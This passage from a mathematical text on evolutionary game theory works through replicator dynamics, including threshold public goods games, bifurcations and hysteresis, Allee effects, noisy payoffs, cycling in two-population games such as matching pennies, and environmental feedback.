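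Evolutionary stability requires this to be positive. If the deviating group uses A more than the others do, p - y is negative, so D must be negative just above p. If the group uses A less, D must be positive just below p. At p = 0 only the first condition applies, and at p = 1 only the second. These are the same conditions under which the population moves back towards p from either side, so the two notions coincide. The proof doesn't assume that D is a straight line, and it also covers rest points with zero slope.

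For hawk-dove, the expression becomes 3ε(1/3 - y)², which is positive for every deviating mix. For instance, if doves replace a tenth of a population at x = 1/3, the share of hawks drops to 0.3. Hawks then earn 0.8 and doves 0.7, so the rest of the population, a third of them hawks, earn 0.733 on average, more than the deviating doves.

A population in which everyone uses A is evolutionarily stable if a > c, or if a = c and b > d. That is, deviants must do worse than A-users against A-users, or do equally well against A-users but worse than A-users against other deviants. This protects only against small groups of deviants. Hofbauer and Sigmund use the term invasion barrier for the share that deviants must exceed to spread. In the stag hunt, the barrier is 1/4 for hare hunters among stag hunters and 3/4 for stag hunters among hare hunters.

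The same mixture arises if a third of the animals always play hawk or if every animal plays hawk a third of the time. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that if genes fix each animal as either a hawk or a dove, no strategy available to an individual is evolutionarily stable, but the composition of the population is, which is why it is called an "evolutionarily stable state".

The equivalence fails with three strategies because a disturbed population no longer has to move along a line. In Taylor and Jonker's counterexample, a deviating group of strategy 1 and strategy 2 users has higher average fitness than the rest of the population, so the original state is not evolutionarily stable. But the strategy 2 users are far fitter than the strategy 1 users, so the group's composition changes as they multiply, and the population circles back to its original state. The group could benefit from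 its higher average fitness only if the strategy 2 users passed some of their fitness on to the strategy 1 users.

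## Nonlinear fitness: several equilibria and sudden collapse

When people meet in random pairs, D(x) is a straight line and crosses zero at most once. In many common situations, D is curved. If a job takes three people, for example, two volunteers achieve nothing until a third joins. Animals have trouble finding mates when they are scarce and crowd one another out when they are plentiful. A curved D can cross zero several times, so a stable mixture can exist alongside a stable pure state. The mixture can also vanish at a value of x far from both 0 and 1.

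### How many rest points a group game can have

In randomly formed groups of N people, D(x) is a polynomial of degree at most N - 1. Let d_k be what a person gains by using A instead of B when k of the other members use A. Then

D(x) = Σ C(N - 1, k) x^k (1 - x)^(N - 1 - k) d_k,

where k runs from 0 to N - 1. D therefore has at most N - 1 interior zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Where D changes sign, stable and unstable rest points alternate, because once D has crossed from positive to negative it can only cross back. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, conclude that at most N/2 interior rest points are stable if N is even, and (N - 1)/2 if N is odd. Groups of five can therefore have two different stable mixtures.

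The signs of the d_k limit the number of zeros. Dividing D by (1 - x)^(N - 1), which is positive, leaves

Σ C(N - 1, k) d_k r^k, with r = x/(1 - x).

This is an ordinary polynomial in the odds of A, and its coefficients have the same signs as the d_k. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive zeros equals the number of sign changes in the coefficients or is smaller by an even number. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) build a general classification on this property in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*. They add that x = 0 is stable exactly when the first nonzero d_k is negative, and x = 1 is stable exactly when the last nonzero d_k is positive.

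Their main application is to public goods. If each A-user contributes at a cost c and everybody in the group enjoys the result, then d_k is the benefit that one more contribution adds, minus c.

- If each contribution adds less than the one before, d_k can change only from plus to minus, and the population has at most one interior rest point, a stable mixture, as in hawk-dove.
- If each contribution adds more than the one before, the change can only be from minus to plus, which gives a threshold, as in the stag hunt.
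- If contributions add little at first, then a lot, then little again, the signs can be minus, plus, minus. Then x = 0 is stable, and either two interior rest points exist or none, except in the borderline case where D just touches zero.

In the third case, the signs alone don't determine how many interior equilibria exist, so one has to check whether the maximum of D is positive. The opposite pattern (plus, minus, plus) can make a mixture and full contribution both stable. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds this outcome when people play both two-player and three-player games, and locates the line of parameters on which the two interior equilibria collide.

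Games with random payoffs rarely have many rest points. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), a review, reports that a three-player game with random payoffs has two interior rest points with probability 61/450, or about 13.6 percent. In Gokhale and Traulsen's simulations, the maximum number of interior rest points became less likely as the number of players grew. But payoffs in real groups are not random, and a simple threshold is enough to produce two interior rest points.

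### A job that takes three out of five

Suppose people form groups of five, and every member gains b if at least three contribute. Contributors pay c whether or not the group succeeds. One person's contribution matters only if exactly two of the other four contribute, and this has probability 6x²(1 - x)². In every other case the contributor pays c and changes nothing. Hence

D(x) = 6x²(1 - x)² b - c.

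The gains d_0 to d_4 are -c, -c, b - c, -c and -c, so they change sign twice if c is below b. The probability of being pivotal is highest at x = 1/2, where it is 6/16 = 0.375. If c/b exceeds 0.375, contributing lowers a player's expected payoff at every x, and contributors die out.

Below that value, setting D to zero gives x(1 - x) = √(c/(6b)). For c/b = 0.2 the right side is 0.1826, and the solutions are 0.240 and 0.760. D is negative near both ends and positive between the two solutions, so the picture is

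● ← ← ○ → → → ● ← ← ○

with an unstable threshold at 0.240 and a stable mixture at 0.760. If fewer than 24 percent contribute at the start, a volunteer is seldom the third, and contributing dies out. If more than 76 percent contribute, most groups succeed anyway and free riders do better. In the stable mixture 91 percent of groups succeed, and contributors and free riders both earn about 0.75b.

The number of contributors that a group needs, m, changes the picture. For c/b = 0.2 and groups of five:

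| Contributors needed (m) | Unstable threshold | Stable state with contributors | Contributors can persist while c/b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.331 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.550 | 0.422 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.940 | 0.422 |
| 5 | 0.669 | 1 | 1 |

With m = 1, a lone contributor always does well, so contributors can spread from any positive share. With m = 5, nobody can free-ride in a successful group, so full contribution is stable. Peña and colleagues prove that a critical cost exists for every m in between. Below that cost there are two interior rest points, a threshold and a stable mixture. There is one at the critical cost and none above it. The proof holds even if each contributor's cost depends on how many others contribute, provided that c scales all of these costs together.

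*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (September 2026) studies a more elaborate model in which being pivotal is also an advantage. Some contributors contribute extra toward a shared protection that works only once enough members support it. Their advantage over ordinary contributors comes only from groups in which they complete the quorum. When the protection is effective enough, a stable mixture of these contributors and defectors appears, but as in the simpler game, populations reach it only if they already contain a fair number of these contributors.

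### The collapse, and why it does not reverse

In the game with m = 3 and b = 1, c now rises slowly. The last column gives the rate at which a small deviation from the stable mixture shrinks.

| c | Threshold | Stable mixture | Groups that succeed at the mixture | Rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.848 | 97% | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 91% | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.338 | 0.662 | 78% | 0.19 |
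| 0.37 | 0.459 | 0.541 | 58% | 0.06 |

As the cost c rises, the threshold and the mixture approach each other, merge at x = 1/2 when c = 0.375, and disappear above that value. This merger of a stable and an unstable rest point is called a saddle-node bifurcation because, in systems with more than one variable, the two points are typically a saddle and a node. Unlike in the linear games, the mixture disappears in the interior of the line, while half the population still contributes and half the groups still succeed. Everyone earns 0.31 just before the collapse and nothing after it, though at that cost each member would earn 0.625 if everyone contributed.

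A small increase in c past 0.375 is enough to cause the collapse, but the collapse can take a long time. For c slightly above 0.375, D is only slightly negative near x = 1/2, so x falls slowly there. Near that point x' is approximately -(1/4)(δ + 3z²), where δ = c - 0.375 and z = x - 1/2, so passing it takes about 4π/√(3δ) units of time. That is about 100 units at c = 0.38 and 320 at c = 0.3755. An observer could mistake the slow decline for a new equilibrium.

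In a finite population, chance can cause the collapse early. Under the local update rule with average payoffs, the earlier noise calculation for 1,000 people gives a standard deviation around the mixture of about 0.02 when c = 0.2, and the threshold is 0.52 away. At c = 0.37 the standard deviation is about 0.05 and the threshold is only 0.08 away, so the population will probably soon cross it, although the equation still predicts a stable mixture.

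If c then returns to 0.2, the mixture at 0.760 exists and is stable again, but the population reaches it only if more than 24 percent still contribute. If c went from just below 0.375 to 0.38, this leaves roughly 50 units of time to reverse the rise. After that, contributors keep declining even at c = 0.2, and stopping the decline takes a much larger cut. Once their share has fallen to 1 percent, contributing gives the higher payoff only if c is below 6 × 0.01² × 0.99², or about 0.0006. No positive cost makes x = 0 unstable, since a lone contributor bears the cost c and never completes a group of three. Mathematicians call such dependence on the past hysteresis. Often a population returns if the parameter moves back far enough, but here a population at x = 0 also needs an outside push, such as a few people who contribute regardless of payoff or frequent enough mutation.

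The trap can disappear if contributors bear the cost only when the threshold is reached, as in games studied by the economists Höffler and Herold and discussed by Peña and colleagues. The gains are then 0, 0, b - c, -c and -c, which change sign only once, from plus to minus. So x = 0 is unstable, and the population moves to a unique stable mixture from any mixed start. With m = 3 and c = 0.2, that mixture is at 0.767, close to the mixture in the original game. Recovery is very slow at first because rare contributors seldom meet two others, and growing from 1 to 2 percent takes roughly 800 units of time.

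### Stag hunts with many hunters

In the worked game, contributors beyond the third add nothing to the benefit. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, let the benefit grow with each contributor beyond the threshold. They mention lionesses in Namibia's Etosha National Park, where some drive prey towards others lying in wait. One or two lionesses cannot hunt this way, three can, and four do better. In the model, a group with k contributors produces nothing if k is below m. Otherwise it multiplies the total contribution kc by a factor F and divides the result equally among all N members.

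The outcome depends on F/N, the share of each contribution that comes back to the contributor once the group is above the threshold. If F exceeds N, contributing gives a higher payoff than not contributing, even in a group of contributors, so x = 1 is stable and a single unstable rest point separates it from x = 0. If F is somewhat below N, the population has an unstable rest point and a stable mixture. If F is lower still, contributors die out from every mixed starting population. Pacheco and colleagues prove in a supplement that the two interior rest points merge at x = m/N.

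For groups of five with m = 3, their formula gives a critical F of about 3.31. At F = 4, the threshold is at x = 0.41 and the mixture at x = 0.82. As F falls to the critical value, the two meet at x = 0.6, so a collapse begins while 60 percent still contribute. They met at x = 0.5 in the worked game. The value is higher here because a contribution also raises the benefit of a group that has already succeeded.

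These results assume a population much larger than the group. If the whole population is a single group, free riders receive the same benefit as contributors without bearing the cost, so contributors always do worse. For N = 10, m = 5 and F = 8, Pacheco and colleagues find that the two interior rest points appear together only once the population exceeds a critical size.

### Finding mates and avoiding crowds

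Groups are not the only source of curved fitness. Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, adds a birth rate to the payoffs from a pairwise game. An Allee effect is a rise in individual growth with density when density is low, and difficulty in finding mates is a well-documented cause. Each type has its own pool of mates and its own limited resource. If u is a type's density as a fraction of the most its environment can support, its birth rate is

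φ(u) = u/(u + a) × (1 - u).

The first factor is the chance of finding a mate, which is one half at u = a (here a is no longer a payoff). The second is crowding. An outside process, such as the dilution of a laboratory culture, keeps the total density at its maximum, so that the densities of the two types are x and 1 - x. Subtracting one birth rate from the other adds the term

φ(x) - φ(1 - x) = x(1 - x)(1 - 2x)/((x + a)(1 - x + a))

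to D. It is positive when x is between 0 and 1/2 and negative when x is between 1/2 and 1, so it favours whichever type is rarer.

The term favors the rarer type even though it includes difficulty in finding mates, because crowding always has the larger effect. For example, when a = 0.1 and x = 0.2, A-users find a mate with probability 0.67 and B-users with probability 0.89, but crowding leaves A-users 80 percent of their births and B-users only 20 percent. The birth rates are therefore 0.53 and 0.18. Without mate limitation, the rarer type would gain even more. The term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so it doesn't change the stability of the two pure states.

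In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs c against either opponent, D(x) is the new term minus c. For a = 0.1, the new term peaks at 0.376, near x = 0.14. If c is above this critical cost, defectors take over as usual. As c falls below it, a saddle-node bifurcation creates a threshold and a stable mixture. At c = 0.3, for example, cooperators die out if they start below 6 percent, and otherwise settle at about 27 percent. They can never become a majority, because the new term is negative above x = 1/2. More severe mate limitation (larger a) lowers the critical cost, from 0.658 at a = 0.02 to 0.176 at a = 0.3.

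A population at the mixture collapses if c rises past 0.376. As in the threshold game, lowering c again does not bring a vanishing minority back, because x = 0 is stable for every positive c. In hawk-dove, the new term leaves a single stable mixture but moves it towards one half. With the payoffs used earlier, the share of hawks rises from one third to about 0.39 for a = 0.1.

### Three stable outcomes

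The stag hunt gains a third attractor. Consider a symmetric version in which matching one's opponent's strategy pays s more than not matching it, whichever strategy that is. Without the birth rates, D(x) = s(2x - 1), and x = 1/2 is an unstable threshold. With them,

D(x) = (2x - 1) × [s - x(1 - x)/((x + a)(1 - x + a))].

The fraction in the bracket is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/(1 + 2a)², or 0.694 for a = 0.1. If s is below 0.694, the bracket is negative around x = 1/2, which makes the even mixture stable. The bracket reaches zero at two other points, placed symmetrically on either side, and these are unstable thresholds. At s = 0.5 they are at 0.126 and 0.874, and the picture is

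● ← ○ → → → ● ← ← ← ○ → ●

with attractors at 0, 1/2 and 1. A population that starts between the thresholds ends evenly split, and the others end up unanimous.

As s rises, the thresholds move toward the middle, reaching 0.286 and 0.714 at s = 0.65. At s = 0.694 all three interior points merge, leaving only the middle one, which is now unstable. This is called a pitchfork bifurcation because the three branches form a pitchfork when plotted against s. It is subcritical because the two outer branches are unstable and exist for values of s at which the middle is stable. In a supercritical pitchfork, the outer branches are stable and start close to the middle, so the population would move away gradually. Here there is no stable point nearby, so the smallest deviation sends the population all the way to x = 0 or x = 1. It stays there if s falls again, because both pure states are stable for every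 positive s.

Let s_A be the extra payoff from matching an A-user over not matching, and s_B the extra payoff from matching a B-user. The two are unlikely to be exactly equal in practice, and when they differ, the pitchfork breaks up into two saddle-node bifurcations. Raising s_B lowers D, which brings the stable mixture and the lower threshold together until both vanish and the population falls to x = 0. Raising s_A makes the mixture merge with the upper threshold, and the population goes to x = 1.

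Kuperman plots these two bifurcations as curves in the plane of s_A and s_B. The curves enclose the region where the mixture is stable and meet at a sharp point, or cusp, at s_A = s_B = 1/(1 + 2a)². The closer the two gains are to the cusp, the less they can differ before the mixture loses stability. With a = 0.1 and an average gain of 0.5, the mixture is stable if the gains differ by less than about 0.13. With an average of 0.65, they can differ by only about 0.015, and at the cusp they cannot differ at all. So two populations with nearly the same payoffs, both evenly split, can collapse to opposite pure states.

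Kuperman stresses that this result requires each type to find mates and experience crowding only within its own type, which is plausible for competing species or bacterial strains but less so for habits within one interbreeding population. The persistence of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore "not a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation", since the term helps any rare type, cooperative or not. If the two types share all crowding and the regulated total density is below its maximum, only mate finding distinguishes their birth rates, so the rarer type does worse instead. With a density at 70 percent of the maximum and a = 0.1, the prisoner's dilemma then has two stable pure states if c is below about 0.26, so cooperation spreads only above a threshold share of cooperators. At the same density with separate crowding and c = 0.05, there are three attractors: full defection,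 42 percent cooperators and full cooperation.

### Random payoffs

Payoffs that vary from day to day can also bend D, even if the variation is unbiased. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, study a pairwise game in which a random shock changes everybody's payoffs at each step, as bad weather affects all farmers. The population follows a Moran process, and fitness is an exponential function of payoff. For weak selection and a large population, the advantage of A becomes

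D(x) + (1/2 - x) S(x)²,

where S(x) is the difference, in suitable units, between the effects of a typical shock on the average payoffs of A-users and B-users. Like D, S is a straight line in x, so the new term is a cubic. With up to three interior rest points, seven patterns of stable and unstable points are possible, compared with four without shocks. One of them has two stable mixtures.

The factor 1/2 - x again favours the rarer type, but for a different reason. In the Moran process, a type's chance of supplying the next offspring is its share of the population's total fitness. Suppose 10 percent of the population use A, and a shock multiplies the fitness of A-users relative to B-users by e, about 2.72, or divides it by e, with equal probability. A's share of total fitness rises to 23.2 percent in the good case and drops to 3.9 percent in the bad case. The average, 13.6 percent, is above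 10 percent because a type with a small share has more room to gain than to lose.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 8 and leaves the cooperator with -1. Without shocks D = -(1 + 6x). If the shocks are proportional to the payoffs, with strength k, the advantage of cooperation is

(1 + 6x) × [k²(1/2 - x)(1 + 6x) - 1].

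The product (1/2 - x)(1 + 6x) equals 1/2 at x = 0 and peaks at 2/3 when x = 1/6. If k² is below 1.5, defectors take over. At 1.5 a saddle-node bifurcation creates a threshold and a stable mixture, which lie at x = 0.03 and x = 0.30 when k² = 1.8. At k² = 2 the threshold reaches x = 0, full defection loses its stability, and cooperators can spread from any positive share. If the shocks then weaken, the mixture persists until k² falls below 1.5. After that collapse, raising k² to 1.8 does not restore cooperation, but raising it above 2 does. Unlike in the threshold game, changing one parameter can both end cooperation and restore it.

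Whether random payoffs can sustain cooperators depends on a detail of how people imitate, one that would not change the rest points if payoffs were constant. Wang and colleagues show that under the Fermi rule with weak selection, the shocks have no effect on the equation. Under this rule, reversing a payoff gap reverses the flow without changing its size, so a good shock and a bad shock of the same size cancel.

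## Why a single equation cannot cycle, and how two populations can

A curved D can give a population several equilibria and make it collapse from one to another. But the share of A can never keep rising and falling in a regular cycle under x' = x(1 - x)D(x), whatever the shape of D.

### Each state has only one velocity

The present value of x determines how fast x changes and in which direction. Suppose that x rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and later returns to 0.4. On the way up, x must pass some state in between, say 0.5, with a positive velocity. On the way down, it must pass 0.5 again with a zero or negative velocity. But the equation gives only one velocity at 0.5, so x cannot return to 0.4. The same argument rules out any other rise followed by a fall, and any fall followed by a rise.

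For the job that needs three volunteers out of five, with b = 1 and c = 0.2, the velocity at x = 0.5 is 0.25 × (0.375 - 0.2), or about 0.044. Because this is positive, the population can cross 0.5 upwards but can never return to it.

Under a single replicator equation, a strategy's share can only rise, only fall or stand still, so it cannot cycle. Because the share must also stay between 0 and 1, it has to approach a rest point or already be at one. It cannot overshoot that point, because its velocity there is zero.

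### A quantity that only falls

A second proof uses a potential, which works like height in a landscape. Let V(x) be minus the area under D between 0 and x, so that the slope of V is -D. As the population moves, V changes at the rate

-D × x' = -x(1 - x)D².

The time derivative of V is negative everywhere except at rest points, so V falls whenever the population is moving. A population that completed a cycle would return to its starting x and therefore to its starting V, which is impossible if V fell throughout the cycle.

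In the stag hunt, D = 4x - 3 gives V = 3x - 2x². V has low points at the two pure states, with V = 0 when everyone hunts hares and V = 1 when everyone hunts stags. Between them, it peaks at 1.125 at the threshold x = 3/4. In any two-player game V(1) - V(0) = (c + d - a - b)/2, so when both pure states are stable, the one with lower V is always risk-dominant.

*Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023) credits the general version of this proof to William Sandholm (2001). The proof applies to games whose payoffs are the slopes of a single function, and to any dynamics in which the population moves, on balance, towards the better-paid strategies. With two strategies such a function always exists, because any continuous D can be integrated. With three strategies it may not exist, and then this proof does not apply.

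### What has to change before cycles can appear

The adjusted replicator equation replaces D with D/F, where F is average fitness, and the Fermi rule replaces it with tanh(βD/2). Both are functions of x alone, so the first proof applies to them unchanged. The first proof also covers mutation and Loginov's rule, under which x can move against the sign of D. The second proof works for the adjusted and Fermi equations because D/F and tanh(βD/2) have the same sign as D.

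For cycles to appear, at least one of four assumptions has to go:

- The state of the population is a single number. With a second variable, such as the make-up of another population, the state of the environment or the population's size, x can have different velocities at the same value.
- The population has no memory. If people react to old information, the velocity at x = 0.5 also depends on where x was some time ago.
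- Time is continuous, so x passes through every value between two states. In discrete steps x can jump over a rest point and back again, as in the population of 101 imitators that alternated between 50 and 51 A-users.
- Payoffs do not depend on the date. If D = cos t at every x, a population that starts evenly split has log-odds of sin t, and x swings between 27 and 73 percent forever.

Dropping an assumption makes cycles possible but does not guarantee them. A finite population also revisits old states by chance, but without a regular rhythm. *Lie algebra structure of fitness and replicator control* (2020) gives an example of the first way to get cycles. It couples the x of a prisoner's dilemma to a second variable taken from control theory, and the pair has periodic orbits although the replicator equation for x has none.

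### Two populations that chase each other

A second population is a more natural second variable. Suppose that members of one population play only against members of another, as males deal with females. Let x be the share of A-users in the first population and y the share in the second. Each population's advantage then depends only on the other's make-up:

x' = x(1 - x)D₁(y) and y' = y(1 - y)D₂(x).

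In the game of matching pennies, a matcher and a mismatcher each show heads (A) or tails (B). The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. A matcher who shows heads earns 2y - 1 on average, and one who shows tails earns 1 - 2y, so D₁ = 4y - 2. The mismatcher's payoffs are the reverse, so D₂ = 2 - 4x, and

x' = x(1 - x)(4y - 2) and y' = y(1 - y)(2 - 4x).

Biologists know this kind of game as the battle of the sexes, a name economists use for a different game. In Dawkins's version, males are either faithful or philanderers, and females are either coy, insisting on a long courtship, or fast. When philanderers are common, coy females do better because they avoid raising offspring alone. Once most females are coy, faithful males do better. Fast females then do better by skipping the courtship, and as they spread, philanderers do better again.

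To see what the equations do, consider the logarithm of x(1 - x). It changes at the rate (1 - 2x)(4y - 2) = -2P, where P = (2x - 1)(2y - 1) is the matchers' average payoff. The logarithm of y(1 - y) changes at the rate (1 - 2y)(2 - 4x) = +2P. The two rates cancel, so the product

Q = x(1 - x)y(1 - y)

never changes. It has its highest value, 1/16, at the centre, where x = y = 1/2. Every lower positive value belongs to a closed loop around the centre, and since the loop contains no rest point, the populations go round it forever.

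A pair that starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0.9 has Q = 0.0225. It passes through x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, then x = 0.5 and y = 0.1, then x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, and returns to its start. The share x equals 0.5 twice per round, first with velocity 0.4 and then with velocity -0.4. A single equation for x would allow only one velocity at x = 0.5, but here the velocity also depends on y, which is 0.9 the first time and 0.1 the second.

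Let u and v be the deviations of x and y from 1/2. Near the centre, where both are small, the equations reduce to u' = v and v' = -u, so (u, v) moves in a circle with period 2π, or about 6.3 units of time. If the populations imitate under the local update rule with w = 1, Δ is 2 and the period doubles to 4π.

Larger loops take longer. The period is 2π divided by the arithmetic-geometric mean of 1 and 4√Q (the common limit reached by repeatedly replacing two numbers with their arithmetic and geometric means). The loop through y = 0.9 takes 8.0 units, the one through y = 0.99 takes 12.1 and the one through y = 0.999 takes 16.6. The populations spend most of this time near the four corners, where each population uses one strategy almost exclusively. The edges of the square form a heteroclinic cycle, a path linking the unstable corners that cannot be completed in finite time.

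Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré suggest using this slowdown as a test of how people learn (*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, 2026). They consider an agent who scores each option by a sum of log-probabilities instead of by its average payoff, as a Bayesian scores hypotheses. In matching pennies, that agent's cycles all have the same period, however extreme the starting beliefs.

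### When two populations cycle

The loops also occur with payoffs other than plus and minus 1, such as Dawkins's original ones, which Claussen lists. A faithful male and his partner each earn 2 if she is coy and 5 if she is fast. A philanderer and a coy female both get 0, but with a fast female he gets 15 and she gets -5. If x is the share of faithful males and y that of coy females, then D₁ = 12y - 10 and D₂ = 5 - 8x. The rest point is at x = 5/8 and y = 5/6, the quantity x⁵(1 - x)³y¹⁰(1 - y)² stays constant, and the period near the rest point is about 3.6.

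The averages of x and y over any loop equal their values at the rest point. The log-odds of x return to their starting value after each loop, so the average of D₁ over the loop must be zero. Because D₁ is a straight-line function of y, the average of y must be 5/6, the value at which D₁ is zero. By the same reasoning, the average of x is 5/8.

Cycles require one population to gain by matching the other while the other gains by differing. If both gain by differing, the interior rest point is unstable. For example, if two populations with hawk shares x and y play the hawk-dove game against each other with V = 2 and C = 6, the difference between their log-odds of hawk changes at the rate (1 - 3y) - (1 - 3x) = 3(x - y). Any initial difference therefore grows, and one population ends up all hawks and the other all doves. A single population playing the same game settles at one third hawks.

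*Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) notes that an interior rest point of such a two-population game cannot be an attractor. This is because each population's log-odds change at a rate that depends only on the other population, so a small patch of starting states may move and stretch, but its area stays the same. The patch therefore cannot shrink to a point or to a limit cycle.

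### How easily the loops break

Closed loops need an exact balance between inward and outward movement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that changing the payoffs does not upset this balance. Changing how a population's velocity depends on its own share can. For example, if mutation adds μ(1/2 - x) to x' and μ(1/2 - y) to y', deviations near the centre shrink at rate μ and the loops become inward spirals. With μ = 0.01, the distance from the centre halves in about 69 units of time, or 11 turns around the centre.

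The choice between forms of the replicator equation now matters as well. In one population it affects only the timing. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, state the general principle: multiplying all the rates by one positive factor leaves the paths unchanged. In matching pennies, however, the two populations have different average fitnesses and so need different factors. Let fitness be 1 - w + w × payoff, with w below 1/2. The matchers' average fitness is 1 - w + wP and the mismatchers' is 1 - w - wP, so under the adjusted equation the logarithm of Q changes at the rate

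2wP/(1 - w - wP) - 2wP/(1 - w + wP) = 4w²P²/((1 - w)² - w²P²).

This is never negative, and it is zero only at moments when x or y equals 1/2. Q therefore rises towards 1/16, and the populations spiral in to the centre. Each population's average fitness is higher while it is becoming more uniform than while it is becoming more mixed. The adjusted equation divides by average fitness, so outward movements are slower than inward ones. Under the Fermi rule, the loops change shape but remain closed, because the rate of change of each population's log-odds still depends only on the other population.

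The inward pull is weak near the centre. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007), in *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, show that the distance r from the centre shrinks there at the rate (w/(1 - w))² × r³, averaged over a round. At w = 0.5, r takes about 37 units of time, or six rounds, to fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and another 150 units to fall to 0.05. Each further halving takes four times as long as the one before.

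### Finite populations spiral outward

Random changes push the other way. Suppose each sex has M members who follow the local update rule. The payoff effects on Q cancel on average, as they do in the equation. But each random step of 1/M in x lowers x(1 - x) by an average of 1/M², and steps in y do the same to y(1 - y). The expected value of Q therefore falls at the rate 2Q/M, however strong selection is. It halves in about 0.35M units of time. Near the centre, even at w = 1, this is less than three rounds for M = 100 and about 275 rounds for M = 10,000. So in their 2005 paper Traulsen and colleagues call the closed orbits "a spurious result", valid only for infinite populations.

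Under the Moran process, selection pulls the populations inward, as in the adjusted equation, while noise pushes them outward. Traulsen and colleagues found in simulations that, on average, populations below a critical size spiral out to the edge, where strategies disappear, while larger ones spiral in towards the centre.

Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, estimates the critical size by averaging the drift over all mixed states. For weak selection the inward and outward effects balance at

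M = 25/w²,

which is 2,500 members of each sex for w = 0.1. The exact number depends on how one averages, as Claussen acknowledges. Very close to the centre noise always prevails, because the inward pull there is so weak. In two simulated runs with w = 0.5, a population with 50 of each sex soon lost strategies, while one with 10,000 approached the centre.

Claussen also proves that the reversal cannot occur under any rule in which the difference between the two switching probabilities is a smooth function of the payoff difference, such as the local update and Fermi rules. Under any such rule, the average drift is the same as without selection. The reversal requires dividing by the population's average payoff, since a version of the Moran process that instead compares payoffs with the average linearly shows no reversal.

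Even above the critical size, the mixture is temporary. Cremer and colleagues calculate that under the Moran process the mean time until strategies disappear grows exponentially with M. Until then, the populations wander widely around the centre. Their typical distance from it shrinks only as M^(-1/4), so populations a hundred times larger stay about three times closer, compared with ten times closer near an ordinary stable rest point.

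### One population with more strategies

A single population with fixed linear payoffs can follow closed orbits if it has at least three strategies, as Hofbauer and Sigmund show for a rock-paper-scissors game in which wins and losses balance. A limit cycle needs at least four strategies. *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics* (Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives two four-strategy games in which populations that start near a limit cycle converge to it.

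## Fitness that depends on a changing environment or population size

In matching pennies, each population keeps changing the payoffs of the other. A resource that a population uses up and restores can play the same part. On a rich pasture herders gain by overgrazing, but once the pasture is bare, restraint may pay better. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, couple the replicator equation to a resource of this kind. Let n be its state, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full), and let A-users be cooperators, who restore it, while defectors deplete it:

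x' = x(1 - x)D(x, n) and n' = εn(1 - n)[θx - (1 - x)].

The number θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource divided by the rate at which defectors deplete it, so n rises whenever x exceeds 1/(1 + θ). The number ε sets how fast the resource changes compared with the population. Payoffs are a weighted average of the payoffs in two games, with weight n on the game for a full resource and 1 - n on the game for a depleted one.

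In their first example, the game for a full resource is the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 and an advantage for cooperators of -(1 + x). When the resource is depleted, cooperators and defectors swap payoffs and the advantage becomes 1 + x. With θ = 2, the equations are

x' = x(1 - x)(1 + x)(1 - 2n) and n' = εn(1 - n)(3x - 1).

There are five rest points. Four are the corners of the square, where everybody uses one strategy and the resource is either full or depleted. All four are unstable. At x = 1 and n = 1, for example, a few defectors among the cooperators would spread. The fifth is at x = 1/3 and n = 1/2. Around it the quantity

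[n(1 - n)]^(1/ε) × x(1 - x)/(1 + x)²

stays constant, as Q did in matching pennies, so every other mixed starting state lies on a closed orbit. Cooperators spread while the resource is poor and restore it, then defectors spread and deplete it. Near the rest point, one round takes about 9.4/√ε units of time.

*The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas* (Brown and Taddei, 2007) presents an earlier model in which payoffs depend on the amount of a lasting public good, and therefore on past as well as present cooperation. Brown and Taddei report oscillations in some games, but Weitz and colleagues note that these do not persist.

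### Leading and following

The closed orbits depend on the exact symmetry of the payoffs. In general, four numbers matter. Weitz and colleagues assume that all four are positive, and Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, give them memorable names:

| | Everyone else defects | Everyone else cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cooperating, resource depleted | p₀, "lead an environmental movement" | p₁, "follow an environmental movement" |
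| Gain from defecting, resource full | q₀, "follow a gold rush" | q₁, "lead a gold rush" |

Weitz and colleagues show that the interior rest point is unstable if

q₀/q₁ > p₀/p₁.

This condition is equivalent to p₁q₀ > p₀q₁, meaning that the product of the two gains from following is larger than the product of the two gains from leading. In the symmetric example both products are 2. In the main asymmetric example, p₀ = 0.25, p₁ = 1.5, q₀ = 0.25 and q₁ = 0.5. The products are then 0.375 and 0.125, so the rest point at x = 1/3 and n = 2/3 is unstable.

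To see what the inequality does, let n_c(x) be the resource level at which cooperators and defectors earn the same. With these payoffs,

D(x, n) = (0.5 + 1.5x)(n_c(x) - n), where n_c(x) = (1 + 5x)/(2 + 6x).

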